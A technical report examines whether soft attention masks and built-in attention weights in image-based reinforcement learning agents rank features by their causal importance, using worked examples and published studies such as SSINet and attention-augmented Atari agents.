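# Testing whether a soft attention mask ranks features by their importance to an agent

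## What a soft attention mask shows, and what importance can mean

A soft attention mask assigns each part of an artificial agent's view a number between 0 and 1 that scales that part. A 1 leaves the part unchanged, a 0 removes it, and a number in between fades it. Researchers train these masks to explain agents that have learned to play video games or steer cars from images, and usually draw them as heatmaps, with brighter colours for higher numbers. If the ball in a game is brighter than the score display, the ball may matter more to the agent, as most viewers will conclude, but the mask alone does not show this, partly because "matters more" can mean several things.

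### The agent, its frame and the mask

The agents are trained by reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning that works by trial and reward. At each step, the agent takes in the state of its environment, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Training pushes it towards actions that raise the total reward, called the return. The agent's policy is the function it has learned from states to actions. A policy can be deterministic, with one action for each state, or stochastic, with a probability for each action (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). A value function estimates the return the agent can expect from a state if it follows its policy. When the agent gets only partial information about the state, that information is called its observation.

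For agents that work from images, the observation is a frame or a short stack of frames. In *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020) trained masks for game-playing and driving agents. The game agents played Atari games and received four stacked greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels. The driving agent drove in the Duckietown simulator, received a colour image of 120 by 160 pixels, and output a forward speed and a steering angle.

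The mask m holds one number per pixel, and the masked frame is the pixel-by-pixel product m ⊙ s, where s is the original frame. A pixel of brightness 200 with a mask value of 0.5 becomes 100. Multiplication fades pixels towards black, so a pixel that is already black stays the same whatever its mask value. Shi and colleagues had this problem in the game Tennis, where a feature the agent needs is black, and they avoided it by adding a small amount to every pixel.

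This report uses an invented example throughout. The game is like Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The background is grey, so a mask can dim every object, even a hole in the wall. One frame contains five objects, and a trained mask gives them the values below, each averaged over the object's pixels.

| Object | Mask value | A pixel of brightness 200 becomes |
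|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.9 | 180 |
| Paddle | 0.8 | 160 |
| Gap in the wall | 0.6 | 120 |
| Score display | 0.5 | 100 |
| Border | 0.2 | 40 |

This is a soft mask. A hard mask contains only zeros and ones, so it either keeps a feature fully or removes it. On the same frame, a hard mask might keep the ball, the paddle and the gap and remove the other two objects, but it would not rank the three it kept.

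The mask in the table is also a post hoc mask, meaning that it was trained after the agent was finished, with the agent's weights frozen. The agent does not need it to play. Built-in attention consists of weights that the agent computes and uses when it chooses an action, and it is trained together with the rest of the network. Shi and colleagues used a post hoc mask because adding attention means changing an agent's internal structure, which does not help with an agent that is already trained.

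A post hoc mask and built-in attention can look identical as heatmaps, but they need different checks. A post hoc mask describes the agent from outside, and it may not fit an agent that never used it. Built-in attention weights are part of the agent's computation, but a large weight may not mean a large influence on the action, because later layers can amplify or ignore what the attention lets through.

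### Where, in what order, and by how much

The table can be read in three ways, each making a stronger claim than the last. The weakest claim is that the information the agent needs is in the ball, the paddle, the gap and perhaps the score display, and hardly at all in the border. The second reading adds an order of importance, with the ball above the paddle and the gap above the score display. The third also treats the sizes of the differences as meaningful. The ball's value is 0.4 higher than the score display's and 0.1 higher than the paddle's, so on this reading the difference in importance between the ball and the score display is four times that between the ball and the paddle.

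The published evidence for such masks is mostly about location. Shi and colleagues fed masked frames to the frozen agent and found that it chose almost the same actions as before. In Duckietown they also marked by hand the features that the agent ought to use, the right edge line and the dashed centre line, and measured how much of that area the mask covered and how much of the background it removed. They chose those lines because the reward favours keeping to the lane and because human drivers use them, so the measure compares the mask with human expectations. These tests don't show whether the ball matters more to the agent than the paddle. If their mask values, 0.9 and 0.8, were swapped, the covered area would stay the same, and quite possibly so would the action.

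In the same paper, Shi and colleagues still claim that the mask shows the order of importance. They write that the depth of colour in their heatmaps reflects the relative importance of features, while two older methods can only locate them. A section later they are more careful, writing that the mask value intuitively indicates relative importance but "it is not strictly verifiable". To address this, they trained several masks under increasing pressure to keep less of the frame and watched which features survived.

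That is a large concession, because a heatmap whose order can't be trusted is just a blurry hard mask. It may also be larger than necessary, since order and amounts can both be tested. The later sections test those two and mostly set location aside. But before testing whether the ball is more important than the gap, we have to decide what "important" means.

### Necessary, sufficient, or helpful on average

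*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) examines 26 methods for explaining models and finds that all of them measure the effect of removing features. Each method combines a way of removing features, a model behaviour to measure, and a way of summarizing the results. These three choices can be combined freely, and two methods that differ in only one of them can give different scores.

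In that survey, Covert and colleagues sort the summaries into those that score each feature and those that select a set of features. The mask-training methods, which are close relatives of the soft mask, fall under selection. Selection methods are designed to decide whether each feature is in or out, so ranking features by mask value uses them for a different purpose.

A ranking of features could reflect their necessity or their sufficiency. A feature is necessary if removing it changes the action, and a set of features is sufficient if keeping only that set preserves the action. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines both formally. Let f(x) be the model's output on the full input, and let f_S(x) be its average output when the features in the set S keep their true values and the others are drawn from a reference distribution. The set S is sufficient,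 within a tolerance ε, if f_S(x) is within ε of f(x). It is necessary, within ε, if removing S brings the average output within ε of what it would be if every feature were drawn from the reference distribution. Because that condition is so demanding, "necessary" will keep its weaker meaning here, which requires only that removing the feature changes the action.

*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) measures the necessity and sufficiency of single features by changing inputs. For necessity, it changes one feature alone and counts how often the output changes. For sufficiency, it holds that feature at its actual value, lets all the others vary, and counts how often the output can still be made to change.

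The third candidate is the average contribution of a feature over many combinations of the others. Its standard form is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. Let v(C) be the output when only the features in C are known, and let n be the number of features. The Shapley value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ],

where the sum runs over every set C that leaves i out. In words: add the features one at a time, note how much the output moves when i arrives, and average over all possible orders of arrival. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate it with a parliament in which two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2, and a vote needs a simple majority. Any two parties can pass a vote and no party can do it alone, so each gets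 a Shapley value of one third. The party with 2 seats counts for as much as the party with 49.

These meanings give different results even for a simple function. Suppose y = max(x1, x2), both inputs equal 1, and removing an input sets it to 0. If either input is removed, y is still 1, so neither is necessary. If only one input is kept, y is also 1, so each is sufficient by itself. The average contribution is taken over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. The first input added raises y from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each input averages one half. The importance of x1 is therefore 0 if importance means necessity, 1 if it means sufficiency, and one half if it means average contribution.

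At least the two inputs tie under every meaning. Add a third input and the ranking itself turns over. Let y = max(x1, x2) + 0.3 × x3, with all three inputs equal to 1:

| Input | Drop in y when it alone is removed | y when it alone is kept | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

When importance is measured by removal, x3 is the most important input and the other two have no importance. But x3 ranks last in the other two columns. The arithmetic is correct in every column, so whether a mask that ranked x3 last would be right depends on the meaning of importance.

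Agents can have this structure. Beechey and colleagues describe a vehicle that reaches a junction with a road sign giving a direction (right) and a distance (10 miles). One version of the vehicle turns right if it can read either item and otherwise picks a side at random, so hiding only one item doesn't change what it does. Knowing both items raises the probability of a right turn from 0.5 to 1, and the Shapley value splits that rise evenly, giving 0.25 to each. A second version follows only the direction, so the direction gets the full 0.5 and the distance gets nothing. The two versions behave identically when the whole sign is visible, so watching them drive under that condition would not reveal the difference.

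In the invented game, the gap and the score display could form such a pair. Removing a brick raises the score, so both objects carry information about progress in the game, and an agent that uses this information can get it from either. Removing only one object at a time would then make both look useless. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) evaluates subsets of features to find such interactions, which tests of single features miss. In the max example, the pair {x1, x2} is necessary even though neither member is necessary alone. A mask with one number per object cannot show that an agent needs at least one of two objects.

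Of the three meanings, Shi's kind of mask comes closest to sufficiency by construction. The training rewards a mask that keeps as little of the frame as possible while the agent still acts as before. An earlier method has the same aim, and *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* describes it as a search for a small sufficient set that relaxes the choice between including and excluding a feature to a number between 0 and 1. The paper also points out that a sufficient set may not be necessary, which happens whenever the features outside it also carry important information. So a high mask value is some evidence that the feature belongs to a set that was enough for the action, but much weaker evidence that the agent would act differently without that feature.

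### Important to which output?

After choosing a meaning of importance, we still have to specify what the feature is supposed to influence. Beechey and colleagues distinguish an agent's behaviour (the action it takes), its outcomes (such as the return it collects) and predictions of those outcomes (such as a value function's estimate of the return). They complain that earlier work often mixed these up.

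Their vehicle example shows that a feature can determine an agent's action without affecting its return. The vehicle loses 1 point for every action and gains 10 for reaching the destination. At the first junction, left and right turns lead to the destination by routes of equal length, so the expected return is 8 either way. The sign there determines which way the vehicle turns, so it is important for the action, but its importance for the outcome is exactly zero. At the second junction, the sign points left and a right turn leads off the map. A vehicle that can read this sign has an expected return of 9, while one that guesses has an expected return of 4, so the sign matters for both the action and the outcome.

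A feature can be useful for predicting an agent's return without affecting how the agent behaves or performs. A vehicle that follows only the arrows ignores the printed distances, but an onlooker would find them very useful for predicting its return. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, concluded that Shapley values computed on a value function explain the value function as a predictor and have no bearing on how the agent behaves or performs. In the invented game, an agent might use the score display to estimate how much reward is left while it picks its moves from the ball and the paddle alone.

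Shi's masks concern actions, since the training compares the agent's action on the masked frame with its action on the full one. They may not reflect importance for the return. The agent's average return over 15 episodes was higher with the mask than without it on nine of ten Duckietown maps. Shi and colleagues read this as a sign that the mask filters out irrelevant information, which is plausible. But it also means that a mask trained to preserve the agent's actions changed its returns, so a ranking of features by their effect on single actions may not hold for a whole drive.

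### Saliency and causal effect

A saliency map is any heatmap that scores parts of an input by their supposed importance to the output, such as a soft mask drawn in colour. The causal effect of a feature is how much the agent's output or behaviour changes when that feature is changed and everything else is held fixed. A saliency map is the product of some procedure, while causal effect is a fact about the agent that has to be found by experiment. If blanking the score display would make the agent move the other way, while filling in the gap would make no difference, then the mask in the table ranks those two objects in the wrong order by causal effect, even though it located both.

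A score can be wrong in a more basic way, by crediting a feature that the agent never uses. Beechey and colleagues take the function f(x1, x2) = x1, which does not depend on x2, and suppose that x2 is correlated with x1. Computing a Shapley value requires filling in the missing input. If the filled-in values preserve the correlation, x2 gets some of the credit because knowing it helps to predict x1. If they do not preserve it, x2 gets zero, which matches its lack of causal effect. But this second method also creates inputs that could never occur. In the invented game, it would produce a frame with a high score above an untouched wall, and an agent's reaction to such a frame may mean very little.

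Researchers have not been careful to distinguish saliency from causal effect. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (*Exploratory Not Explanatory*, 2019) started from 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about how a reinforcement learning agent behaves. Those 11 papers made 46 claims based on the maps. All 46 treated the bright regions as the agent's focus, and 40 also proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three claims came with further experiments.

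Experiments by Atrey and colleagues show why that matters. In Amidar, an Atari game in which the player traces out a maze while dodging enemies, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. When they altered the displayed score in several ways, the agent's reward fell by different amounts, so the display causally affected performance. But the saliency on the display followed nearly the same course as in the unaltered game, and its brightness was a poor guide to how much each alteration reduced the reward.

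The maps in those experiments came from gradients, from blurring small regions and from masking whole objects, not from a trained soft mask, so the result is only a warning about Shi's masks. The paper's distinction between changing the picture and changing the game state does apply to them directly. Dimming the ball's pixels changes only the picture and can produce a frame that the game would never draw. Moving the ball changes the game state, and the game then draws a proper frame of the new situation. Both count as changing the feature, and an agent that barely reacts to the first may react strongly to the second.

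## How a mask trained after the agent gets its values

The values in a soft mask are set by an optimisation, so their meaning depends on what the optimisation rewards. Shi and colleagues produce their masks with a network they named SSINet, short for self-supervised interpretable network. Its training doesn't measure the causal effect of any single feature, although one version of their paper is titled *Self-Supervised Discovering of Causal Features* (2020). A few small calculations show how far a mask value can be from the feature's causal effect.

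### From recorded play to a mask

SSINet requires an agent that has already been trained, and Shi and colleagues trained theirs with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The agent's network has an encoder, which condenses the frame into a small stack of feature maps, and an action predictor, which turns those maps into an action. The action is a pair of numbers between -1 and 1 in Duckietown, and a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, in the Atari games. The researchers then let the trained agent play on its own and recorded 50,000 frames, each with the action the agent chose.

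The second stage freezes the encoder and the action predictor and trains only a new decoder. The decoder enlarges the encoder's feature maps to the size of the frame, using a design adapted from U-Net, a network for labelling every pixel of an image. Its last step applies the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), at each pixel, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A z of 0 becomes 0.5 and a z of 4 becomes 0.98, but no finite z gives exactly 0 or 1.

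In each training step, the decoder produces a mask, which is multiplied by the frame. The frozen agent takes the masked frame and outputs an action. A loss function compares this action with the recorded one and adds a penalty for how much of the frame the mask kept. The training algorithm then adjusts the decoder's weights to lower the loss. Once trained, the decoder needs only one pass to produce a mask for a new frame.

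Each pixel gets one mask value, which applies to all three colour channels in Duckietown and to all four stacked frames in Atari. The mask therefore cannot keep a spot in the newest frame and remove the same spot in an older one, even though a moving ball sits at different pixels across the four frames. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2021) remove this restriction with a successor method, described in *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, that gives each frame in the stack its own mask values. They again freeze the agent's encoder and train only a decoder on top of it. They argue that reusing the encoder lowers the risk of overfitting and keeps the mask consistent with what the agent extracts from the frame.

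### What the loss rewards

For one frame s with recorded action a and mask m, the loss is

L = ½ ‖f(m ⊙ s) − a‖² + α ‖m‖₁,

where f is the frozen agent and ‖m‖₁ is the sum of all the mask values. The first term is half the squared change in the action. It is zero when the masked frame produces the recorded action, so on its own it would be satisfied by a mask of all ones. The second term is the sparsity penalty, which on its own would drive every value to 0. Training looks for the cheapest compromise. A feature's effect enters only through the combined change in the action, after the mask has dimmed everything at once.

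Alpha sets the weight of the mask penalty relative to the action term. The example commands in the published code, which shiwj16 released as *SSINet*, use 0.02 for Duckietown and 0.005 for Atari, but the effect of these values depends on how the penalty is scaled. A Duckietown mask has 120 × 160 = 19,200 values, so if the penalty is a plain sum, keeping the whole frame adds 384 to the loss. The action term can't exceed 4, because each of the two outputs can change by at most 2. Any mask that kept more than the equivalent of 200 full pixels would then have a higher loss than one that blacked out the whole frame. The lane lines alone probably cover more than that, so the implementation presumably averages or rescales the penalty.

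Mask methods for image classifiers have the same difficulty. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, object that the model's response, the mask's area and its smoothness are "not commensurate", so different weights give different masks with no clear way to compare them. They instead fix the area in advance and look for the mask of that size with the largest effect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, lists lower sensitivity to the penalty weight as an advantage of this approach. The trade-off remains, since smaller target areas in *Extremal Contours* (2025) preserve less of the model's internal representation of the image.

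### The best mask for a linear agent

A linear agent is simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose it outputs one number, and feature i adds a contribution c_i to that number when fully visible and m_i × c_i when the mask scales it by m_i. Let R be the total contribution masked away, R = Σ (1 − m_i) c_i. The loss becomes

L = ½ R² + α Σ m_i.

Raising m_i slightly lowers the action term at a rate of c_i × R and raises the penalty at a rate of α. If c_i × R is greater than α, raising m_i lowers the sum of the two terms, so m_i should rise until it reaches 1; if c_i × R is less than α, m_i should fall to 0. The best mask can give a feature a fractional value only when c_i × R equals α exactly.

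The table compares four masks for three features with contributions of 4, 2 and 1, where alpha is 0.5. The last mask's values are proportional to the contributions, as a reader of the heatmap might expect.

| Mask | R | Action term | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| (1, 1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1.25 | 1.375 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| (1, 0.5, 0.25) | 1.75 | 1.53 | 0.875 | 2.41 |

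The second mask is the best possible mask. With R = 0.5, the products c_i × R are 2, 1 and 0.5, so the first two are above alpha and the third equals it. The features with contributions of 4 and 2 therefore both get a mask value of 1, although one contributes twice as much as the other. The proportional mask has the highest loss in the table.

This solution preserves some of the order. When all contributions are positive, a feature with a strictly higher mask value contributes at least as much as a feature with a lower one. But most of the ranking is lost to ties, and features with equal contributions can get unequal mask values. For example, with two features that contribute 1 each and alpha again at 0.5, the masks (1, 0.5), (0.75, 0.75) and (0.5, 1) all have the same loss, 0.875.

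With two outputs, as in Duckietown, c_i and R become pairs of numbers, and the same rule applies to their dot product. At most two features can then satisfy the equality, unless some contributions happen to line up. If the driver is linear and the mask has one value for each of 19,200 pixels, the best mask would be fully black or fully white at almost every pixel.

The shape of the loss also affects the mask. The 2021 method uses an unsquared distance for continuous actions. For a linear agent with one output and positive contributions, the best mask under this loss would fully keep every feature whose contribution exceeds the penalty weight and fully remove the rest. Shi and colleagues describe the method's mask values as relative degrees of causal contribution, but they also warn that frames with lower saliency may still be important and that the degree of saliency is related to the choice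 of penalty weight.

### Large objects pay more

The penalty applies to each pixel, but viewers read the heatmap in terms of objects. For a linear agent, whether a pixel stays depends on that pixel's own contribution, so an object's average contribution per pixel matters rather than its total.

Suppose the ball in the invented game covers 4 pixels and contributes 2 to the output, or 0.5 per pixel. The paddle covers 40 pixels and contributes 4, or 0.1 per pixel. With alpha at 0.2, the best mask keeps the ball fully and gives the paddle an average value of 0.5. R is then 2, so R times the contribution per pixel is 1 for the ball, well above alpha, and exactly 0.2 for the paddle. The heatmap shows the ball as twice as important as the paddle, even though removing the paddle would change the output by 4 and removing the ball would change it by only 2.

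So the mask can reverse the importance ranking of two objects even when the agent is linear and every contribution is positive. Whether it does in practice depends on how much the objects differ in size. For example, it would tend to rank a score display made of large digits too low relative to a ball of a few pixels.

### Where values between 0 and 1 may come from

Trained masks for image classifiers mostly match the binary solution. In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, Phang, Park and Geras (2020) trained networks similar to SSINet, with a sigmoid output and a penalty on the sum of the mask. Most of these networks produced values close to 0 or 1. Fong and colleagues also aim for a nearly binary mask, but their method allows values in between because gradient-based optimisation needs a continuous range. Given that aim, a value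 of 0.6 is a by-product of the optimisation.

Shi's heatmaps have intermediate shades, and Shi's claim about relative importance depends on them. If these masks behave like the linear solution, something other than relative importance explains most of those shades. The explanations below are inferences, because nobody has traced the shades in Shi's masks to their causes.

One candidate is the smoothness of the decoder. It builds the mask by enlarging low-resolution maps, so neighbouring pixels are likely to get similar values. Fong and colleagues show that ordinary smoothing lowers the peaks of a mask below 1, and lowers them more for small objects. Suppose a decoder in effect replaced each value in a row of pixels with the average of three neighbours. An object one pixel wide would fall from 1 to 0.33, and one three pixels wide would fall to an average of 0.78. The wider object would then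 look more important, although both started at 1.

Training may also stop before the mask values have settled. The slope of the sigmoid is m(1 − m), which is 0.25 at a mask value of 0.5 and about 0.05 at a value of 0.05, so the gradient shrinks as a value approaches 0 or 1. Only the penalty acts on pixels that hardly affect the action. If alpha is small, the values of these pixels may still be falling when training ends, in which case they would reflect how long the decoder trained.

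A third possibility is that the agent tolerates dimming. Suppose the agent reacts to an object whenever its pixels are brighter than 100, however much brighter they are. The mask value can then fall to just above 0.5 for a ball of brightness 200, and to just above 0.8 for an object of brightness 125, before the agent stops reacting. If both reactions matter enough to outweigh the penalty, the loss favours those values. The dimmer object gets the higher value even if losing the ball would change the action far more. A stable, fully trained intermediate value can therefore measure how faint a feature can become before the agent stops responding to it, rather than how important the feature is.

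### Features that cancel or duplicate each other

The contributions so far have all had the same sign, but contributions can also cancel. Contributions of 3, 2 and −2 give an output of 3, and a mask can remove the second and third features together without increasing the action term. The best mask is (1 − α/9, 0, 0) for any alpha below 9. With this mask R equals α/3, and the products c_i × R are α, 2α/3 and −2α/3. The first product equals alpha, which is the condition for a fractional mask value, and the other two are below alpha, which is consistent with their mask values of 0.

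At an alpha of 0.02, the mask is (0.998, 0, 0). But removing only the second feature changes the output from 3 to 1, and removing only the third changes it from 3 to 5. Removing only the first changes the output by 3, so all three features are necessary. A viewer who trusted the heatmap would wrongly conclude that the agent ignores the second and third.

A driving agent could plausibly work like this in the middle of its lane, if the lines on either side pushed the steering in opposite directions by the same amount. Shi's masks kept both lines, so perhaps the agent did not combine them this way. Or the decoder, which has to produce masks for thousands of frames, may have learned to keep both lines because their effects cancel in only some of those frames.

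Redundant features produce a similar error. In the earlier example of an agent that outputs the larger of two inputs, both equal to 1, one visible input is enough for the full output. If the mask gives that input the value m and the other input 0, the loss is ½(1 − m)² + αm, which is lowest at m = 1 − α. With α = 0.1, the masks (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) are equally good, and both are better than any mask that keeps both inputs. Training has to favour one input even though the function treats them identically, and which one it favours may depend on the decoder's random starting weights.

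De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, describe a related problem they call hindsight bias, in which a method may drop an input after the fact even though the model used it. They trained a small network to decide whether a sequence of digits contains more 8s than 1s, and it was over 99 percent accurate. An exact search for the smallest set of digits that preserves the answer kept only one, such as an 8. To be so accurate, the network must have counted both the 8s and the 1s, so a single 8 explains very little of how it reached its answer.

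To fix this, they trained one masking network over the whole dataset and gave it access only to the model's hidden states. On the digit task, the network spread its values evenly over all the 8s and 1s when it read the layer that separates the queried digits from the rest. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (2020) applies the same fix to networks that process graphs and states the condition behind it, that the masking network should not have access to the model's final prediction.

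SSINet has part of this protection because it uses one decoder for all frames. But the decoder's input is the same feature maps that a two-layer action predictor uses to compute the action, so the decoder can probably predict the agent's action. It could then keep just enough of the frame to reproduce that action, much as the exact search did. Shi and colleagues did not test for this, but a test could follow the digit task, with an agent whose use of each object is known in advance.

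### Objects that are already black

Multiplying a black pixel by any mask value leaves it black, so lowering the mask value there never changes the action and always reduces the penalty. The best mask value for a purely black pixel is therefore 0, even if the pixel belongs to an important object.

Such an object can still disappear, but only if the mask darkens its surroundings. A black ball is visible on a grey court because the court is lighter, so if the mask darkens the court, the ball merges with it. To keep the ball visible, the mask has to keep some of the court around it, and the heatmap would show a bright ring with a dark centre.

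The workaround mentioned earlier, adding a small amount to every pixel before applying the mask, only partly solves this. If the amount is 10, a black object has a brightness of 10 when the mask keeps it and 0 when the mask removes it, so its mask value now makes a difference, but a small one. For a linear agent, a pixel's contribution is its weight times its brightness, so a feature at brightness 10 contributes a twentieth as much as an equally weighted feature at brightness 200. The contrast can also flip. If the mask keeps the object and removes the court, the agent sees a faint light object on black, whereas in training it saw a dark object on a lighter court. The workaround makes it possible to locate black objects, but their mask values are hardly comparable with those of bright ones.

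Other methods change what replaces a removed feature. Fong and colleagues blur it, so a removed black object leaves a grey smear. De Cao and colleagues point out that multiplying by zero assumes that zero carries no information. They replace a masked input x with m × x + (1 − m) × b, where the replacement b is also learned. Shi and colleagues themselves criticise earlier work for covering parts of an image with a constant colour, which adds unwanted information, and this criticism also applies to black.

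### How well the mask locates what the agent uses

There is fairly good evidence that SSINet's masks highlight the right places, and none of these calculations shows otherwise. In Shi and colleagues' sequences from lane following and the games Assault and Tennis, an agent that saw every frame through the mask chose almost the same actions as the original agent. The masks kept the road's edge line and dashed line, the enemies and health points in Assault, and the players and ball in Tennis.

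Matching actions is weak evidence by itself, because a mask of all ones would match them perfectly. A match is more informative when the mask removes more of the frame. If most of the frame goes dark and the action stays the same, then the kept region as a whole, at the brightness the mask gave it, was enough for that action.

Phang and colleagues warn that a mask trained against a fixed classifier can learn to perturb the image in ways that produce the desired output without highlighting sensible regions. To avoid such artefacts, they penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, which earlier researchers had found crucial. SSINet also trains its mask against a fixed network, but its loss has no such penalty, so it relies on the decoder's design to keep the mask smooth. Its masks do highlight recognisable objects, so they are unlikely to work through artefacts alone.

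A mask should also depend on the agent it explains, and the masks in Shi and colleagues' study did vary between agents. The mask for their PPO driving agent removed most of the background, whereas the masks for agents trained with two other algorithms covered nearly all of the lane lines but also much of the background. A decoder that had only learned to find lines would probably not produce this difference. Phang and colleagues tested their own masks more directly by replacing the classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer. The masks grew less similar to the originals as they randomised more layers.

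The masked agent's higher returns on nine of the ten Duckietown maps, all except a winding route called S-turn-city, are harder to interpret. The agent had learned on a single map, named "empty", so most of the comparison took place on roads that were new to it, and removing an unfamiliar background might well help it there. But a mask that only described the agent would leave its returns roughly unchanged. This mask also changed the agent's behaviour, so the masked agent is in effect a different agent that drives slightly better.

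The loss itself causes some of the change in the agent's output. In the linear example with contributions of 4, 2 and 1, the best mask lowers the output from 7 to 6.5, because removing the remaining error would increase the penalty by more than it reduced the error term. Small steering errors of this kind on every frame can add up over a drive and make the agent perform better or worse. When Shi and colleagues trained masks for one agent with different values of alpha, the masked agents earned different returns on the same map.

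Fong and colleagues found a similar result in an image classifier. When their mask kept about 15 percent of a picture of a porcupine, the classifier's score for "porcupine" was higher than for the complete picture. This is less surprising than the SSINet result because their method searches for the highest score, while SSINet's loss penalises any departure from the original action and does not include the return.

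The mask's effect on behaviour also complicates Shi and colleagues' explanation of failures. In corners surrounded by grass and a lake, they saw the bright area of the mask move from the edge line to the background before the car got stuck, and they concluded that the agent's attention had shifted. The agent's training map had no such corners. If the 50,000 recorded frames also came from that map, the decoder wasn't trained on such corners either. The decoder might therefore have been wrong while the agent was still following the line, and the heatmap would look the same in both cases. Distinguishing the two would require changing the grass or the line in the original frame and seeing which change affects the unmasked agent's steering.

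## Why attention weights built into an agent need their own check

When attention is built into an agent, a heatmap of the weights accurately shows one step of the agent's computation, because it doesn't rely on a separate decoder that could be wrong about the agent. But the heatmap may not rank features by their effect on the action, because that effect also depends on what the weights multiply and what later layers do with the result.

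### Queries, keys and values

In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) trained agents with built-in attention on 57 Atari games. The first part of the agent, a convolutional network with a memory, turns each frame into a grid of 27 by 20 cells. Each cell holds 128 numbers that describe its part of the frame. Eight form the cell's key, which helps determine how much attention the cell gets. The other 120 form its value, the information the cell passes on. The agent appends a fixed code for the cell's position to both the key and the value.

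A second network with a memory picks the actions. At each step it produces four queries from its state at the step before. A query is a list of numbers as long as a key, and it works like a search term. The agent multiplies query and key number by number and adds up the products, which gives the cell a score s_i. The softmax function then turns the 540 scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

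A_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j).

With only three cells, scores of 2, 1 and 0 would become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Finally, the agent multiplies each cell's value V_i by its weight A_i and adds up the results to get the answer to the query, a = Σ A_i V_i. Each of the four queries has its own weights and answer. The second network gets the four answers, the queries, and the last action and reward, but not the grid itself.

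Mott and colleagues trust the map because of this bottleneck. Whatever the second network learns about the current frame has to pass through four weighted sums, and a cell with a weight near zero adds almost nothing to them. They write that the attention allows "direct observation of the information used by the agent", and that, compared with other saliency methods, it gives more assurance that the bright regions cause the actions. But they concede that the maps may not fully explain a decision. The bottleneck did not make the agent weaker. Its median score was 407 percent, on a scale where 100 percent is human performance, while the better of two agents without attention had a median of about 285 percent.

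### What the agent's designers checked

Mott and colleagues tested the map in three ways. In one, they set every weight below a tenth of the largest to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and ran the trained agent 15 times. In Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest and Space Invaders, it scored 88, 89, 116 and 98 percent of its score with the full weights, with uncertainties of 11 to 29 percentage points. So the agent can mostly do without the low-weight cells, although a moderate loss in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man is possible. The test doesn't check the order of the remaining cells, because it keeps both a cell at 90 percent of the largest weight and a cell at 20 percent without showing which the agent needs more.

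They also pasted a fish into the frames of Seaquest, at a time and place where the real game never shows one. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it and fired. Because the fish existed only in the picture, the shot had no effect, and the agent turned back and fired again. This intervention shows that an object with high attention had a causal effect on the agent's behaviour. Testing the ranking would require several objects with different attention weights and comparing how strongly the agent reacts to each.

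For the third check, Mott and colleagues blurred the frame at one point at a time and measured how much the action probabilities and the value estimate changed. In Ms. Pac-Man, the resulting maps looked much like the attention maps, but they give no correlation coefficient. The check suggested that the four sets of weights, called heads, have different functions. One head matched the blur map for the action. Another, which followed possible paths farther ahead, matched the blur map for the value estimate. Two cells with equal weights in different heads can therefore affect different outputs, and anyone who averages the heads into one heatmap assumes that a weight counts the same in each.

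### Why a weight alone does not fix a contribution

In the sum a = Σ A_i V_i, each cell contributes its weight times its value. Halving the weight and doubling the value leaves this product unchanged. Softmax weights must add up to 1, so if one cell's weight falls, another's must rise, but that other cell's value can shrink to compensate. The table shows two networks that give the same answer for one frame of the invented game, with each value reduced to a single number.

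| Cell | Weight, network 1 | Value, network 1 | Weight, network 2 | Value, network 2 | Contribution in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.6 | 2 | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Gap | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Border | 0.1 | 2 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |

Both networks output 2. The first heatmap ranks the ball above the gap, and the second ranks them the other way round.

The two networks can match on every frame. Suppose network 2 multiplies each cell's weight by a factor c (0.5 for the ball, 2 for the gap and 1 for the border) and divides the cell's value by c. In this frame the new weights happen to add up to 1. In other frames they won't, so the softmax divides them by their total, Z, which also divides the answer by Z. But if each value also includes the number 1/c, the weighted sum of these numbers is exactly 1/Z, and a later layer can use it to restore the original answer. Network 2 then chooses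 the same action as network 1 on every possible frame. No experiment that changes the frame and records the action could distinguish the two networks, so the ball and the gap have the same causal effects in both, and at most one of the two heatmaps can rank them correctly.

Trained networks may not drift this far, since training could favour one version for reasons other than the reward. But the reward depends only on how the agent plays, so it does not favour a heatmap that ranks features correctly.

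Erasing a weight is a better test than reading it, because both networks give the same result. Suppose we set the ball's weight in network 1 to zero and rescale the other two to add up to 1. The answer is still 2, because every value is 2, and network 2 also arrives at 2 once it has applied its correction. In general, erasing cell i in network 1 lowers the answer by

A_i (V_i − a) / (1 − A_i).

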